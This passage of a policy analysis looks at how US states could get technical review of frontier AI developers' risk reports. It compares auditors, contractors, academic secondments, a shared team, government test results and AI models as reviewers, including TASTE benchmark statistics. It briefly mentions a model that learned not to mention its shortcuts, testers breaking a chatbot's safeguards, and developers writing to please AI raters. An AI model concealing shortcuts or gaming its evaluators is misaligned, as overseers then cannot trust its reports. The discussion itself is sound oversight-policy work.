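Private verifiers are not bound by the state pay scale and can offer whatever salaries their clients' fees will support. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead, a 12-person team would cost $4.2 million. That is about 1.5 times what California's governor proposed for SB 53 in 2026–27, but only 0.84% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. However, verifiers would be hiring the people best suited to technical reading. If auditing becomes compulsory before more people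 learn to do it, a state office could find its own posts even harder to fill.

### Who pays the auditor

Developers usually pay the evaluators who audit their systems. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Under SB 813, a verifier may charge the company reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result.

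That rule prevents a crude bribe, but a developer can still choose a different verifier next year. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they can keep working with them. The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter METR. The pressure also isn't only financial, since an evaluator that took no fee would still need the developer's permission to see unreleased models.

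The November recommendations include an option for state officials to assign evaluations to auditors. A developer could then pay for the work without choosing who did it. Anthropic has suggested government funding or a common pool of money so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Each change alone would only partly remove an auditor's incentive to favor the developer. If the state assigned the auditors and also paid them from a pool, they would have little to gain from a favorable report.

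Assigning auditors would require the state to have some technical knowledge. An official would have to know that a team with an excellent record in cybersecurity might be a poor choice to assess a claim about pathogens. The state would also have to notice when an auditor's reports were consistently too generous. It could have a second auditor repeat a small share of the assessments without seeing the first results, and ask its own technical reader to look into any large differences.

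### Contractors

A state could instead hire experts directly by the hour, as California's Department of Justice plans to do for SB 53. California generally reserves state work for civil servants but allows contracts for expertise that the civil service lacks. Contractors work for the state rather than the developer, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, many will also want work from the labs.

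Contractors cost far more than employees for regular work. At the $400 an hour assumed earlier, a contractor working New York's 37.5-hour week for a full year would cost $780,000. That is about six times the salary and pension cost of a new employee at grade 27, and more than three times the cost if the state matched Google DeepMind's midpoint salary. A contractor is cheaper than the grade 27 employee for up to about 320 hours a year, and cheaper than an employee on the matched salary for up to about 610 hours.

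Suppose five large developers each send four summaries a year. If a general evaluation expert spent 40 hours on each, the work would take 800 hours and cost $320,000 at $400 an hour, so the state should employ that person if it can. A biologist might need only eight hours per summary to review the passages on pathogens. That comes to 160 hours a year, or $64,000, which is too little work for a full-time job.

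The employee would also make the contractor more useful. It is expensive to ask a contractor who charges $400 an hour a question as broad as whether a report is good. An employee who had already read the report could ask whether the virology questions were harder than those in a standard textbook, and could tell if the answer avoided the point. The state would have to confirm that its law allowed it to share the confidential summaries with a contractor before sending them.

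### Experts on loan from universities

California has repeatedly used academics to design AI policy. University researchers helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 drew on, and three of Newsom's four advisers this autumn hold academic posts. But developers submit summaries every three months, so reviewing them is ongoing work rather than a single project like advising on a law.

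A secondment of a year or two would suit that schedule better. The researcher would have a job to return to and would stay on the university's payroll, so the state pay scale would not apply. The federal act that lets federal agencies borrow professors also lets them lend staff to states. But CAISI has few people to spare, and the Trump administration is unlikely to lend them to help enforce laws it wants to challenge.

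A state would need to consider conflicts of interest here too. A machine learning professor may receive research funding or free computing from a developer, consult for one, or have students who hope to work at one. The state could ask about these ties before choosing someone, but it probably could not exclude everyone who had any.

The main drawback is a lack of continuity. If two visitors served two-year terms staggered by a year, one of them would always have read the previous year's summaries. The state would still need a permanent employee to keep the records, explain the statute to newcomers and notice when a developer made an unannounced change to how it reported a result. That employee could have less research experience than the visitors, but would have to understand their reasoning well enough to defend it after they had left.

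*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to carrying out SB 53. According to its contributor notes, Michael Chen worked on it at the University of Oxford and has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The office now has at least one employee who has studied the law and its technical problems closely, though one recruit doesn't establish that it can judge an evaluation. Of the guide's 18 writers and advisers, two others have gone to frontier developers, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

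### A team shared between states

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, and the same large developers must comply with all three. One shared team could read each developer's public framework once for all three states. It would also be large enough to include a biologist, a security specialist and several people who had built evaluations, a combination no state is likely to employ on its own.

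Five people on Google DeepMind's midpoint salary of $213,500, plus a pension worth 15% of salary, would cost about $1.23 million a year. Split among three states, that is about $409,000 each, slightly more than New York would pay for three new readers of its own at grade 27. Each state would have the use of all five better-paid specialists. New York might be able to recover its share from developers, since they already pay for administering the RAISE Act.

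The legal work would be harder than funding the team. If one of the three states employed the team, that state's pay scale and hiring rules would apply, so a university or a jointly controlled nonprofit might be a better employer. The states may also need new agreements, or even new laws, to let the same people read the confidential summaries a developer sent to each state. Until then, the team could work on published documents, which contain most of the technical material.

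Even with a shared team, each state would need some technical staff of its own. New York developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the shared team might be busy with a request from California when a report arrives. Each state also has to decide what a finding means under its own law. One technical reader in each office could review the reports and help interpret the findings, and could call the shared team's five specialists when a question was too difficult. The arrangement would also survive a change of government in one state.

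### Test results from CAISI and UK AISI

States can already use anything the two government testing bodies publish. CAISI is less dependable because the administration can stop it from publishing, as it did in June. UK AISI still publishes, but its choices of which models to test and what to release are not based on what US states need to know.

A test result is most useful when it contradicts a developer's claim. Suppose a developer told California that its safeguards would hold off skilled attackers for weeks, and UK AISI then got past them in six hours, as it did with OpenAI's chatbot. An official could see the conflict without repeating the test, but would have to find out whether the claim and the test concerned the same version of the model, whether the testers had unusual access, and whether the developer had fixed the weakness before release.

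A good result gives the state much less information. If UK AISI tried and failed to get a model to help with a cyberattack, the model might be safe, or the testers might have run out of time. The official would need to know how hard the testers tried, and whether the company has a newer internal model that could do what the tested one could not. Only someone with experience of evaluations would reliably ask these questions, so published results give a technical reader better evidence but cannot replace one.

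### AI models as readers

Agencies short of staff could use AI models, which can read a 186-page risk report in minutes and cost very little, but the best evidence on whether models have the necessary judgment is discouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to 50%, the result expected from guessing, and a third scored below that.

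With only 92 pairs, luck can noticeably affect a score. The best model's 60% is about 55 correct answers, compared with 46 from guessing. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 50% to 70%, and the model may have had some skill or almost none. Choosing the best of several models also makes a lucky score more likely. The gap between the model and humans is more convincing because the human score of 77% is well outside that range, though it is also an estimate.

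Humans also made many mistakes. If two people each matched the labels 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 35% of pairs. A majority vote among three such people would be right 87% of the time. A majority vote among three independent readers with the model's 60% accuracy would be right only 65% of the time, and three copies of one model would probably do worse because they tend to make the same mistakes. A state would therefore gain more from a second or third human opinion than from running the same model repeatedly.

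Technical reading and choosing between proposals both require a sense of whether a method could produce convincing evidence, and nobody has written a procedure for judging this. A model that can't distinguish a promising experiment from a weak one may also fail to detect that a bioweapons test was too easy.

But the tasks differ, and some of the differences favor the models. Judging a proposal involves forecasting how the work will turn out, while a risk report describes finished work, much of which can be checked against other evidence. A model with the raw data could probably find an error like the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey faster than a person could. Models are also well suited to comparing this year's framework with last year's, listing every change to a threshold and checking that all ten required topics are covered.

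Other differences make the state's task harder than TASTE. In TASTE, each proposal can be compared with a rival, while a state official has to decide whether a single document is good enough. The document's author also has a financial reason to make it persuasive, and it may omit the most important fact, as in a summary that gave only Google's 61% figure.

TASTE therefore gives a state good reason not to let a model make the final judgment, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can help with the rest. A more relevant test would use documents like those officials receive. An office could take published risk reports, remove a crucial figure or insert a faulty comparison, and count how many of the flaws each model found and how many false alarms it raised. Using METR's reviews as an answer key would take less work, but those reviews may be in newer models' training data, so new flaws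 would be a fairer test. The office would need a technical reader to create the flaws and later to decide which of the model's warnings to raise with the developer.

Frontier developers make the best models, so a state could end up using Claude to assess Anthropic's safety case. Using a competitor's model instead would expose Anthropic's confidential summary to that competitor, unless the contract and the technical setup prevented it. An open-weight model on the state's own computers would avoid both problems, though it would be less capable. Developers might also learn to write in ways that AI models rate highly, just as Google's model learned not to mention its shortcuts. An official might notice this by reading a random sample of the documents without the model's help.
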